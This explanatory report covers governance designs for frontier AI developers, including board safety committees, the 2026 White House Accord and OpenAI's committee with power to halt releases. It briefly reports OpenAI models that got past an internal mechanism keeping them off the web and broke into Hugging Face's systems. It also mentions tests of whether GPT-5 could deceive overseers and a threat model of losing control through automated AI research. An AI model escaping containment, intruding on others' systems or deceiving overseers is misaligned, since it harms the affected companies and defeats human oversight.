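# Proposed governance designs for developers of advanced AI

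## What a board does and what the proposals would change

Corporate governance is the rules and habits that determine who directs a company, who oversees those people and who can replace them. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, start from the arrangement most American companies use, in which shareholders elect a board of directors and the board appoints and supervises the managers. Scholars, legislators and some of the developers themselves have proposed changes to this arrangement because a mistake with an advanced model could injure people who own no shares and have no vote in the company. Some proposals would give a committee of directors the power to stop a release. Others would have a regulator vet directors before they serve, seat employees or government appointees on the board, let outside trustees choose directors, or require developers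 to hold a federal charter to operate.

### What the board decides, and who elects it

Much of the American law on boards comes from Delaware, where many large companies incorporate. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, the state's short public guide to that law, lists long-term plans and strategy among the board's decisions, along with hiring and firing executive officers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that publishes principles of corporate governance, adds annual budgets, large acquisitions, executives' pay and the amount of risk the company will accept.

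Managers do the rest. Apart from certain major transactions, such as mergers, Delaware law does not fix which decisions they must bring to the board. The release of a new AI model is on its face a product decision, and a chief executive can make it alone unless the board has reserved it for itself. (Germany and some other countries divide the work between two bodies, a management board of executives and a supervisory board that appoints and monitors them, often with employees among its members.)

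Shareholders normally cast one vote per share. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director without giving a reason, although they usually need one where directors serve staggered terms. Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery repeated this rule in 2010. A charter can instead let one class of shares elect its own directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause, and it can give some directors more votes than others.

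Whoever holds most of a company's votes controls its board, even if they own only a small part of its equity. The Court of Chancery ruling *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) records that Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6% of Meta's equity but a majority of its votes, because the shares that insiders hold carry ten votes each. He can therefore choose the members of the board that supervises him. At young companies, venture capital firms often hold most of the votes between them, so the board answers mainly to them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how these firms buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, and insist on board seats to reduce their risk.

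### Committees and independence

A board committee is a group of directors to which the board assigns a task. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) requires most listed companies to have three committees, which cover the audit of the accounts, executives' pay and the nomination of new directors. Only independent directors may sit on them. Managers have an obvious interest of their own in all three areas, which is the usual reason for giving a matter to a committee instead of the full board. The exchange does not require a committee for product safety.

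Delaware law lets a board delegate all of its powers to a committee, except over the bylaws and matters that shareholders must approve, so a safety committee could have a veto over releases without a new statute. Most committees have less power. The OECD describes their role as monitoring and advice, with the whole board still responsible for decisions. A board that grants a committee power by resolution can generally revoke it by another resolution.

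An independent director, in the ordinary sense, has no employment, business or financial tie to the company that would bias their judgement. Stock exchanges set specific tests for this. Under the NYSE rules, a director fails if the company employed them in the last three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period on top of directors' fees. A director also fails if their current employer's business with the company exceeds $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. The board judges whether any other tie matters.

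These tests leave an important gap for AI. The New York exchange tests for independence from management, so even a very large shareholding does not disqualify a director. An investor who could gain or lose a fortune on the next release can count as independent. Many countries also ask that some directors be independent of the controlling shareholders. On the New York exchange, by contrast, if one holder has more than half the votes, the company needs neither an independent majority nor independent committees for pay and nominations. These rules do not apply to companies that have not listed their shares.

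### Care and loyalty

Directors manage other people's property, and the law gives them two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Delaware judges consider how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. Directors breach this duty only if they are grossly negligent, which the State of Delaware explains as departing drastically from what a careful director would do. Even then, the company's charter may excuse them from paying damages. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a director who has no reason to doubt a reassuring but incomplete report is fairly safe from liability.

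The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders and to keep their private interests out of their decisions. They may not break the law to make a profit, however large. The duty of loyalty also includes the duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks.

If most directors have no conflict of interest and they act in good faith and with due care, a court will not second-guess their decision. Lawyers call this the business judgment rule. It covers decisions that turn out badly, and it applies to a cautious delay as well as a hasty release.

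### Why a loyal board may accept a risk to outsiders

Suppose a developer has a model ready. Releasing it has a 90% chance of earning the company 100 and a 10% chance of causing 2,000 of harm. The company can lose at most 500, because that is all it has. Beyond that point it is bankrupt, and the people it injured carry the other 1,500 themselves. The expected values are:

- for the company, 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = +40
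- for society as a whole, 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

A board that serves its shareholders faithfully will approve this release. Nobody has lied to the board, and its members may have no conflicts of interest.

With the same stakes, the company should hold the model back only if the chance of disaster exceeds one in six (about 17%), while the threshold for society is one in 21 (a little under 5%). Between those two figures, a loyal board releases a model that society would want held back. Spending on safety has the same problem. A measure that removed the danger completely would be worth up to 60 to the company and up to 210 to society, so the company will turn down many measures that are worth their cost to society.

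Director independence does not change this sum. A well-informed director with no ties to management still calculates +40 if her duty is to the shareholders. Managers may well often misjudge or hide the 10%, and better information helps in those cases, but it does not address the 1,500.

The example leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay. If success also brought outsiders a benefit of more than about 122, the release would be worth it for society too. Economists call effects on outsiders externalities, and these can be harmful or beneficial. Laster cites research as something a company produces too little of because others share the gain. An overseer who counted only harms would sometimes block releases that the public ought to want. There is also no reliable figure for the 10%.

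In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, James McRitchie sued Meta's directors. He argued that most shareholders hold investments across the economy and so lose when one company profits at everyone else's expense, and that the directors owed it to those shareholders to consider that loss. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, and said the point was so basic that no Delaware court had needed to state it. To illustrate the conflict between a company's profits and the wider economy, he described a factory that chooses a cheaper, dirtier process. Its owners keep all of the extra profit but feel only a small part of the pollution.

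He qualified this by saying that directors can and should consider harm to outsiders where it affects the company's own long-term value, because a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper. That is sound, but the 500 in the example already includes this effect. Outside harm reduces the company's value through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and the company can't lose more than it has.

*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, accepts the result but criticises the wording as too broad, because a board may still choose to reduce harm to outsiders even if nothing compels it to. That freedom is wide in practice, since the business judgment rule means that a board that held the model back would rarely lose in court. But the shareholders, who would have given up an expected 40, could easily vote the directors out.

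A company can also change its directors' duty through its charter. The charter can narrow the company's purpose or make it a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how much weight the 1,500 should get.

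Not everyone agrees that these changes belong in company law. Laster called state corporate law a poor vehicle for them because companies that disliked strict rules in Delaware could incorporate elsewhere. He drew on Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who had argued in 2012 and 2015 that for-profit companies will pursue profit by every legal means and that governments should regulate the harm directly. By 2021 Strine had more sympathy for changing companies from within, partly because he thought corporate power had weakened the political process that was supposed to produce the regulation. Another objection, from economics, is that directors who served investors with stakes in every competitor might cut output and raise prices, which would benefit those investors but hurt everyone else.

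The case for regulating AI directly is strong, but the example limits which kinds of regulation would work. A fine or damages award after the disaster cannot close the gap, because the company has nothing left to pay with. The remaining options are rules that apply before release, compulsory insurance, or people inside the company who have the power to refuse and a reason to do so. The governance proposals are attempts at the last option, although some also involve a regulator.

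### Five questions for comparing the designs

The designs look very different on paper, but the same five questions apply to each of them.

1. Who chooses the overseers? Shareholders do by default. A change of chooser matters less than it seems if the law still obliges every director to serve the company as a whole, as the OECD recommends even for directors whom employees elect.
2. What qualifies them? Delaware asks only that a director be a human being, and leaves anything more to the company. The New York exchange wants financial literacy on the audit committee. It has no counterpart for knowledge of AI.
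3. What are they told? Outside directors rarely see what managers see. The OECD suggests direct access to the internal auditor and the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense.
4. What can they stop? Their power may go no further than advice, or it may include a veto, meaning a power to stop a training run or release that management cannot override. Dismissing the chief executive is a power most boards already have, but it is a clumsy way to delay one model.
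5. To whom do they answer? Somebody can remove them, sue them or decline to reappoint them. If that somebody is the shareholder whose release they have just blocked, the veto may not survive its first use.

A weakness in one part of a governance design can undermine the other parts. Experts with a veto achieve little if managers control what information they receive. The same is true of well-informed trustees whose only power is to write letters.

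Where a board's power comes from matters as much as what the power is. A company can make a voluntary promise quickly, and Delaware's flexible charters let it promise a great deal, but the people who made the promise can often revise it when it becomes burdensome. A contract with a state, such as an agreement with its attorney general, lets an outside official enforce the terms, but only while they last and the official takes an interest. A statute also binds companies that would not have volunteered, but a legislature has to pass it, and it may lock in an untested design.

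### What evidence there is

The most relevant evidence comes from AI companies, but they have only a few years of history, much of it known through their own announcements. As a result, much of the argument rests on single episodes such as OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023, which the company reversed within a week. There are much longer records of vetted directors at banks, safety committees at aircraft makers, regulated prices at utilities and worker representatives at German industrial companies. Regulators have had decades to learn to measure most of the dangers in those industries, so a design could work there and still fail for AI. There is good reason to doubt any design that failed even in those industries.

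Statistical studies of ordinary firms have the numbers that both of these lack. They compare, for example, companies with more and fewer independent directors. But companies largely pick their own boards, so a firm may have hired independent directors because it was already in trouble. These studies also usually measure profits or share prices, and by those measures the release in the example would count as a gain of 40.

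## A compulsory safety committee: the Fan and Nguyen proposal and the White House Accord

In a 2025 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, law professors Jennifer Fan of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles and Xuan-Thao Nguyen of the University of Washington propose that states amend their corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee. Any board can already set one up voluntarily, but most can dissolve it just as easily.

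Fan and Nguyen made this proposal after studying OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each of which had adopted an unusual legal structure partly out of concern for safety. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board controlled a for-profit company. Safety staff still kept resigning, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team on "superalignment", OpenAI's name for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than people, until they left in May 2024. Fan and Nguyen took the departures as a sign that the structure did not work, and they would have startups return to a conventional board with one extra committee. The resignations are weak evidence for this. They show that safety staff had lost confidence in the company, but the same people might have left under a conventional board.

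Fan and Nguyen turned to state law because they expected little from the federal government. President Trump had rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI safety before any agency put the order's disclosure requirements into effect, and the Senate's 2024 plan for AI policy contained no bill.

### Three independent experts

The committee would have three members, all of them independent directors and all of them experts in AI safety. They would come from universities, AI labs and other private companies. Fan and Nguyen give the committee four main tasks:

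- keep up with the risks and benefits of AI to the company, with help from experts inside and outside it
- review a compliance framework and recommend it to the full board
- require periodic safety audits, much as an audit committee oversees the audit of the accounts
- set up a system of oversight that holds managers to the framework

Fan and Nguyen also give the committee "enhanced responsibilities" for superalignment, without explaining what these would be. The committee reviews and recommends but has no veto, and the full board decides. OpenAI's existing Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release.

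Fan and Nguyen model their safety committee on the audit committee, and they cite a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, as the precedent. The passages they quote mostly require a listed company to disclose which committees it has. The duty to have them comes largely from the stock exchanges, which can delist a company that doesn't comply. A startup isn't listed, so a state statute would have to both require the committee and enforce the requirement. Fan and Nguyen do not say what would happen to a company that ignored the statute.

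Audit committees can also rely on detailed accounting standards and on outside auditors who check the company's accounts against them. A safety committee would have no comparable standards or outside profession to help it judge whether a model was safe enough to release.

The proposal also doesn't change what directors owe to outsiders. Fan and Nguyen want safety to be a board priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", and they ask the committee to follow risks to the corporation. Better information would still help in some cases. In the earlier example, if the committee discovered that the chance of disaster was 20% rather than the 10% managers had estimated, the company's expected gain would fall from +40 to −20, and a loyal board would hold the model back. At 10%, the board would approve the release no matter how expert the committee was.

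Fan and Nguyen concede that the rule would cost startups money when they need all they can raise, but argue that the burden is "not too onerous". This is surely right for a company that trains frontier models, since directors' fees and a few audits cost little compared with computing. The article concentrates on such companies, but the proposed rule covers "AI startups" without any threshold of size or capability. A ten-person firm that builds an app on another company's model would struggle to recruit and pay three safety experts, and would have little for them to do. Adding a size or capability threshold would solve most of this problem.

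Finding the experts is harder. There are far more AI safety researchers than the nine needed to fill three seats at each of the article's three companies, but many of those who know frontier models best work for a developer or did so recently. If the statute borrowed the New York Stock Exchange's definition of independence, a developer's former employees would have to wait three years before they could join its committee. A rival's employee might pass that test but would then be reading a competitor's plans for unreleased models. Fan and Nguyen's history of OpenAI's board shows how quickly such conflicts arise. Holden Karnofsky, who ran a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million, left the board in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Reid Hoffman left in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments.

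To help with recruitment, Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body of the firms that finance startups, publish a list of willing candidates. They reason that everybody in venture capital knows everybody else. Those connections would speed up the search, but venture capital firms own large stakes in the companies that the experts would oversee. A director who hoped for a seat on another board would have a reason to stay on good terms with those firms. University researchers have fewer such ties, so a carefully written statute would probably rely heavily on them.

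### The White House Accord

The federal government has since endorsed a board committee but does not require one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

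The companies seem to have written much of the White House Accord themselves. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites an unnamed source who said Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that he sent a draft to other executives and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped bring their companies in.

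The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack into technical systems or enter them in unintended ways.
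2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the teams that run the controls. It receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and it ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

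The Accord is more specific than Fan and Nguyen about where the committee gets its information. If the external auditor reports to the directors without going through the chief executive, managers will find it harder to soften bad news. The Accord is vaguer about the directors. It does not set the number of members or require any expertise, and a company can use its own definition of "independent", even one that includes a large investor.

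The committee's powers depend on how one reads the promise to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Directors who took it seriously might insist that a release wait until engineers had fixed a fault. Others might just ask management whether it had dealt with the fault and accept the answer, and they could also claim to have kept the promise. The Accord gives the committee no explicit power to delay anything.

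The Accord has no means of enforcement either. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalties, appoints no federal agency to supervise the companies and sets no technical standards for the audits. It also does not identify the auditors. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but for now each can choose its own auditor and, as Business Standard noted, its own testing method. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the measures into law.

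The Accord as signed also had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed on some when they met administration officials on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that second date to review compliance with the Accord. An auditor hired at the deadline would have had a month to work by then, on controls whose minimum standards might still be in draft, so the directors could learn little about whether those controls worked.

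The CNA report does not name a committee at any of the six companies. OpenAI already had one that could fill the role. The others could also designate an existing committee, such as the audit committee, because the Accord does not require the committee to be new or to deal only with safety.

That flexibility means a company could satisfy much of the Accord by describing what it was already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already put several of the measures in place, and that such measures do not always work. An OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after it got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

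### An independent committee at Meta

A committee of independent directors at Meta recently had to negotiate with Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, records that holding companies linked to him had about 56.1% of the votes in October 2026. Meta wanted a new class of non-voting shares to help pay for AI. Zuckerberg favoured the idea, provided that neither the new shares nor his own future sales diluted his control. The board thought this unfair to other shareholders and gave the matter to a special committee of directors with no stake in the outcome.

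By September the talks had nearly broken down. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*, the three directors handling them discussed what they could do if Zuckerberg refused to compromise, including resigning. Zuckerberg kept control, but the directors won concessions. He may sell only a limited part of his shares without losing votes, with more freedom the longer he stays at Meta, and he agreed to remain a California resident for eight years, with some exceptions.

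So independent directors can win concessions from a controlling shareholder. But these directors had leverage because the board had to adopt the change to Meta's charter before shareholders could approve it. A safety committee would lack that leverage under the Accord, since Zuckerberg could release a model without asking it. Members who objected could complain or resign, and he has the votes to replace them.

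### What developers had already promised

Support among specialists for a board committee predates both proposals. In 2023, before any developer had published a safety framework, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. Of the 92 experts contacted, 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, including one calling for a board risk committee. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement, and agreement reached 98% for the most popular ones, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. The survey is a useful record of early opinion in a small field. But respondents approved nearly every suggestion, so it is hard to tell from their answers which ones matter most, and they did not have to weigh costs.

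Developers have adopted much less than those experts wanted. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the public documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The paper uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and the highest was Anthropic's 49%.

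OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on having a board committee for risk. OpenAI's framework lets its committee demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse management's decisions. Naver leaves final decisions to the board or its risk committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved changes to the framework and received safety reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. Most of the twelve described a procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but in most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion and the board had little role.

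Four of the six signatories of the Accord (Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) are among the nine. This weakens the charge of box-ticking a little, since for these companies a board committee on AI safety would go beyond anything in their published frameworks. However, Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and they warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. A board could have an active safety committee that the framework never mentions. Anthropic also replaced its framework while Stelling and colleagues were writing, so its scores may be out of date.

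Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because developers have not adopted practices long established in other industries. If so, adopting them would be a fairly simple remedy. This remedy assumes that board risk committees made those industries safer, and there is evidence on whether they did so in banking.

### The bank mandate and its results

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve to mandate a risk committee at every publicly traded bank holding company (the parent company of a bank) with at least $10 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018, in a law meant to reduce the burden on smaller and mid-sized banks. An AI statute could address the objection about cost in the same way, with a threshold based on a company's spending or the computing power it uses for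 training.

The Federal Reserve set out the details in Regulation YY. The committee approves the bank's risk policies, reviews them periodically and oversees how the whole group manages risk. It must meet at least once a quarter and keep records, and it may not have other duties. Its chair must be independent, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The bank must also employ a chief risk officer, who reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

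Fan and Nguyen set a stricter membership requirement than the bank rules do, since all three of their directors must be independent experts. In other respects they ask for less. Their committee only recommends policies, while the bank committee approves them and has a senior executive whose job is to keep it informed. Among the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Anthropic scored above 25% for having such an officer. Most importantly, Federal Reserve examiners inspect large banks and can order them to change. Neither Fan and Nguyen's proposal nor the Accord provides for examiners with these powers.

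The mandate also gave economists a rare chance to measure the effect of a risk committee. Ordinarily they can't separate that effect from a company's reasons for creating a committee, but here the law required one. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, by Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel, Joseph Haubrich and Lalitha Naveen, uses the mandate as a natural experiment. The rules required a committee at banks above $10 billion and also a chief risk officer at those above $50 billion, but some banks already had them. The paper compares the change in risk at banks that had to add a committee or an officer with the change at banks that did not. If risk had fallen by a tenth in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero, because whatever caused the fall also affected banks that changed nothing. The method works only if risk in the two groups would have followed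 the same path without the law.

The study of American banks found no evidence that either the committee or the officer reduced risk. This is the most relevant result available on a compulsory committee, and it should lower expectations for one at AI companies. The study could still have missed a modest benefit, because few American banks are large enough for the rules to apply. Many banks without a risk committee had also handled risk through the audit committee, supervised by examiners, so the new body may have duplicated existing work. An AI developer whose board has never examined safety has more to gain from a first committee, but its directors would have much cruder measures to work with than the loss records and capital ratios available to bank directors.

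Silicon Valley Bank had the required risk committee and still failed in March 2023. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the board and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks, and that examiners had seen some of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

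## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, and agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware back up that power. This makes the committee the main working example of a board-level veto at an AI developer, although most of what it does is confidential.

### From adviser to gatekeeper

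OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to make its first ones. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reported that six employees, including Altman, would sit on it with the three outside directors, which gave employees a two-thirds majority on a committee meant to review their own work.

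OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team earlier that month, and some observers doubted that the committee was a replacement for it. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in Carrier Management (2024), thought the committee completed OpenAI's move to become a commercial entity and would help "streamline product development".

The committee became more independent in September 2024, when Altman left it and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had commanded US Cyber Command. OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until those leaders had dealt with its concerns. The committee had already reviewed one model,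 o1. The board set out the committee's powers in a written consent (a resolution passed without a meeting) dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published two years later.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its business independent and leave the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that funded work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, compares that proposal with the version the attorneys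 general accepted in October 2025. Under the accepted version, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC.

The most important term in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that the commercial company's charter must require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide "safety and security issues". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on these issues, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance those interests against the company's mission.

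In the earlier example, a loyal board approved a release that was bad for society. A director under OpenAI's rule would have to count all possible harm to outsiders and would hold the model back. None of the other designs considered so far would require this. But the rule applies only to safety and security, and the coalition regretted that it does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying.

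The other terms, which Delaware secured in much the same form, concern the committee itself:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. A contract between the nonprofit and the commercial company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require mitigations (measures that reduce a risk), up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
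- Its chair may not sit on the commercial company's board, but has observation rights there. He can attend all board and committee meetings, and he receives the directors' regular papers and any further information they get about safety.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
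- Within a year, a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Without the clause about thresholds, managers could answer an objection by pointing out that the model had passed tests they had written themselves.

Kolter said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They mainly made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Requiring notice protects the committee less than letting the attorney general refuse a change, but the attorney general could argue that abolishing the veto would break OpenAI's promise that the committee "will continue to have" it.

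### A release decision, step by step

Suppose that OpenAI has trained a new flagship model and wants to sell access to it. The decision passes through four stages.

1. OpenAI's staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for biological weapons. Outside laboratories also test early versions. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers or plan laboratory experiments.
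2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body with members from several parts of the company, reviews the results. It assesses the level of risk and the planned safeguards, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, as OpenAI (2025) described the process.
3. If the leaders want to go ahead, they brief the committee on the safety evaluations.
4. The committee reviews the release. It can ask for more evidence, require further safeguards, delay the release or halt it.

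The committee becomes involved late and relies on managers to prepare its briefing. The chair's observation rights give him a second source, although the papers he sees at the commercial company also come largely from managers. Outside testers could be a third source. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They would be more useful to the committee if they reported to it directly.

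If the committee refuses to allow a release, neither Altman nor the commercial company's board can lawfully override it, assuming the unpublished contract matches its description in the California agreement. The nonprofit's full board has more power over the committee because it created it. The board could try to narrow the committee's powers after giving notice, and could probably replace its members without notice, since the notice requirement covers only changes to the committee's authority. After an appointment in September 2026, the nonprofit's board had eleven members, nine of whom, including Altman, also sat on the commercial company's board.

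Investors have less direct influence. Shareholders can remove directors of the commercial company by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A director they removed would keep any seat on the nonprofit's board, and so could stay on the committee. The nonprofit could also weaken its own position, because its control of the company depends on a special class of shares that its board alone can decide to give up.

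The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company. In the restructuring it received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would bias the committee towards speed. The rule against considering shareholders' financial interests should also bar directors from considering the value of the nonprofit's own shares. But a director might still reason that a richer charity could do more for humanity, and it would be hard to show that this reasoning had affected a decision.

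### Release, training and internal use

A veto over release cannot prevent harm that a model does before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during the company's own testing, so blocking their release would not have stopped the attack.

The greatest danger that one committee member describes could also arise before release. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and calls these figures subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them. He argues that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that each generation could then speed up work on the next until people permanently lose control. A developer could go through much of this process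 with models that it used only internally.

The published terms do not make clear whether the committee can stop training. There is a good argument that it can, because the California agreement gives it oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development would ordinarily include training. The approval right covers the company's actions in that whole area. But the only drastic measure the agreement mentions is halting a release, and the phrase "up to and including" suggests that this is the most the committee can require. Halting a training run could be a more severe step. The written consent and the contract might settle the question, but neither is public.

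OpenAI's own safety rules also treat the stages differently. The Preparedness Framework, its main document on managing severe risks, applies to models that OpenAI uses internally and requires the company to stop further development if a model reaches a "critical" level of capability. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says this one covers models it has released and, "in some cases", internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

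Not For Private Gain (2026) called the second framework a watered-down version of the first. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, and both descriptions can be true. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its published framework, and the coalition understands that penalty to apply to the narrower document. If so, the rules on training and internal use would depend more on OpenAI's willingness to follow them, so an explicit committee veto would add most there.

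A veto over training would be harder to operate. Directors can meet and vote on a release because it has a planned date and a set of test results. Training goes on for months while engineers run many smaller experiments, and part-time directors could not approve each one. A workable rule might require their approval before a run above a certain size, or whenever a test finds a new dangerous capability. The company would also need a reliable way to stop work in progress. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists its Control Room tool, announced on 9 November 2026, as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". Such a tool would make a training veto practical, but the committee would still need authority to order its use.

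### How often the committee has used its power

For its first year and a half, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever delayed anything. When O'Brien asked in late 2025, Kolter declined to say because its proceedings were confidential. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

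Kolter testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also asked many times for information or more data before its final review, which had delayed the model too. He said nobody had pushed back.

This sworn testimony is the best evidence that a safety committee at an AI developer can slow a release, and it partly answers Weissman's objection. The frequent requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays, because they suggest that managers could not get a final review until the committee was satisfied with the evidence.

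But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI made them safer in the meantime. A delay of a few days would do the company little harm. Kolter spoke of "requesting" delays, both in court and to O'Brien, although the agreements let the committee require them. Managers agreed each time, so the committee has apparently never had to require one. There is no public record of a long delay to a valuable product that a competitor was about to match, which would be a harder test of the committee's power.

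### The coalition's criticisms

Two of the groups behind Not For Private Gain, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, have long opposed OpenAI. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, during the Musk case. The groups' criticisms still deserve attention because they rest largely on the agreements, court testimony and OpenAI's own announcements.

The most practical concern is that the committee's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, said in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in November 2025, that leaving the job to "four volunteer corporate directors" would be a big failure. The coalition's September 2026 review found no public sign that anyone at the nonprofit oversaw the company full-time. The nonprofit had announced its first full-time hires in March, mostly to give out grants,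 and still had no chief executive.

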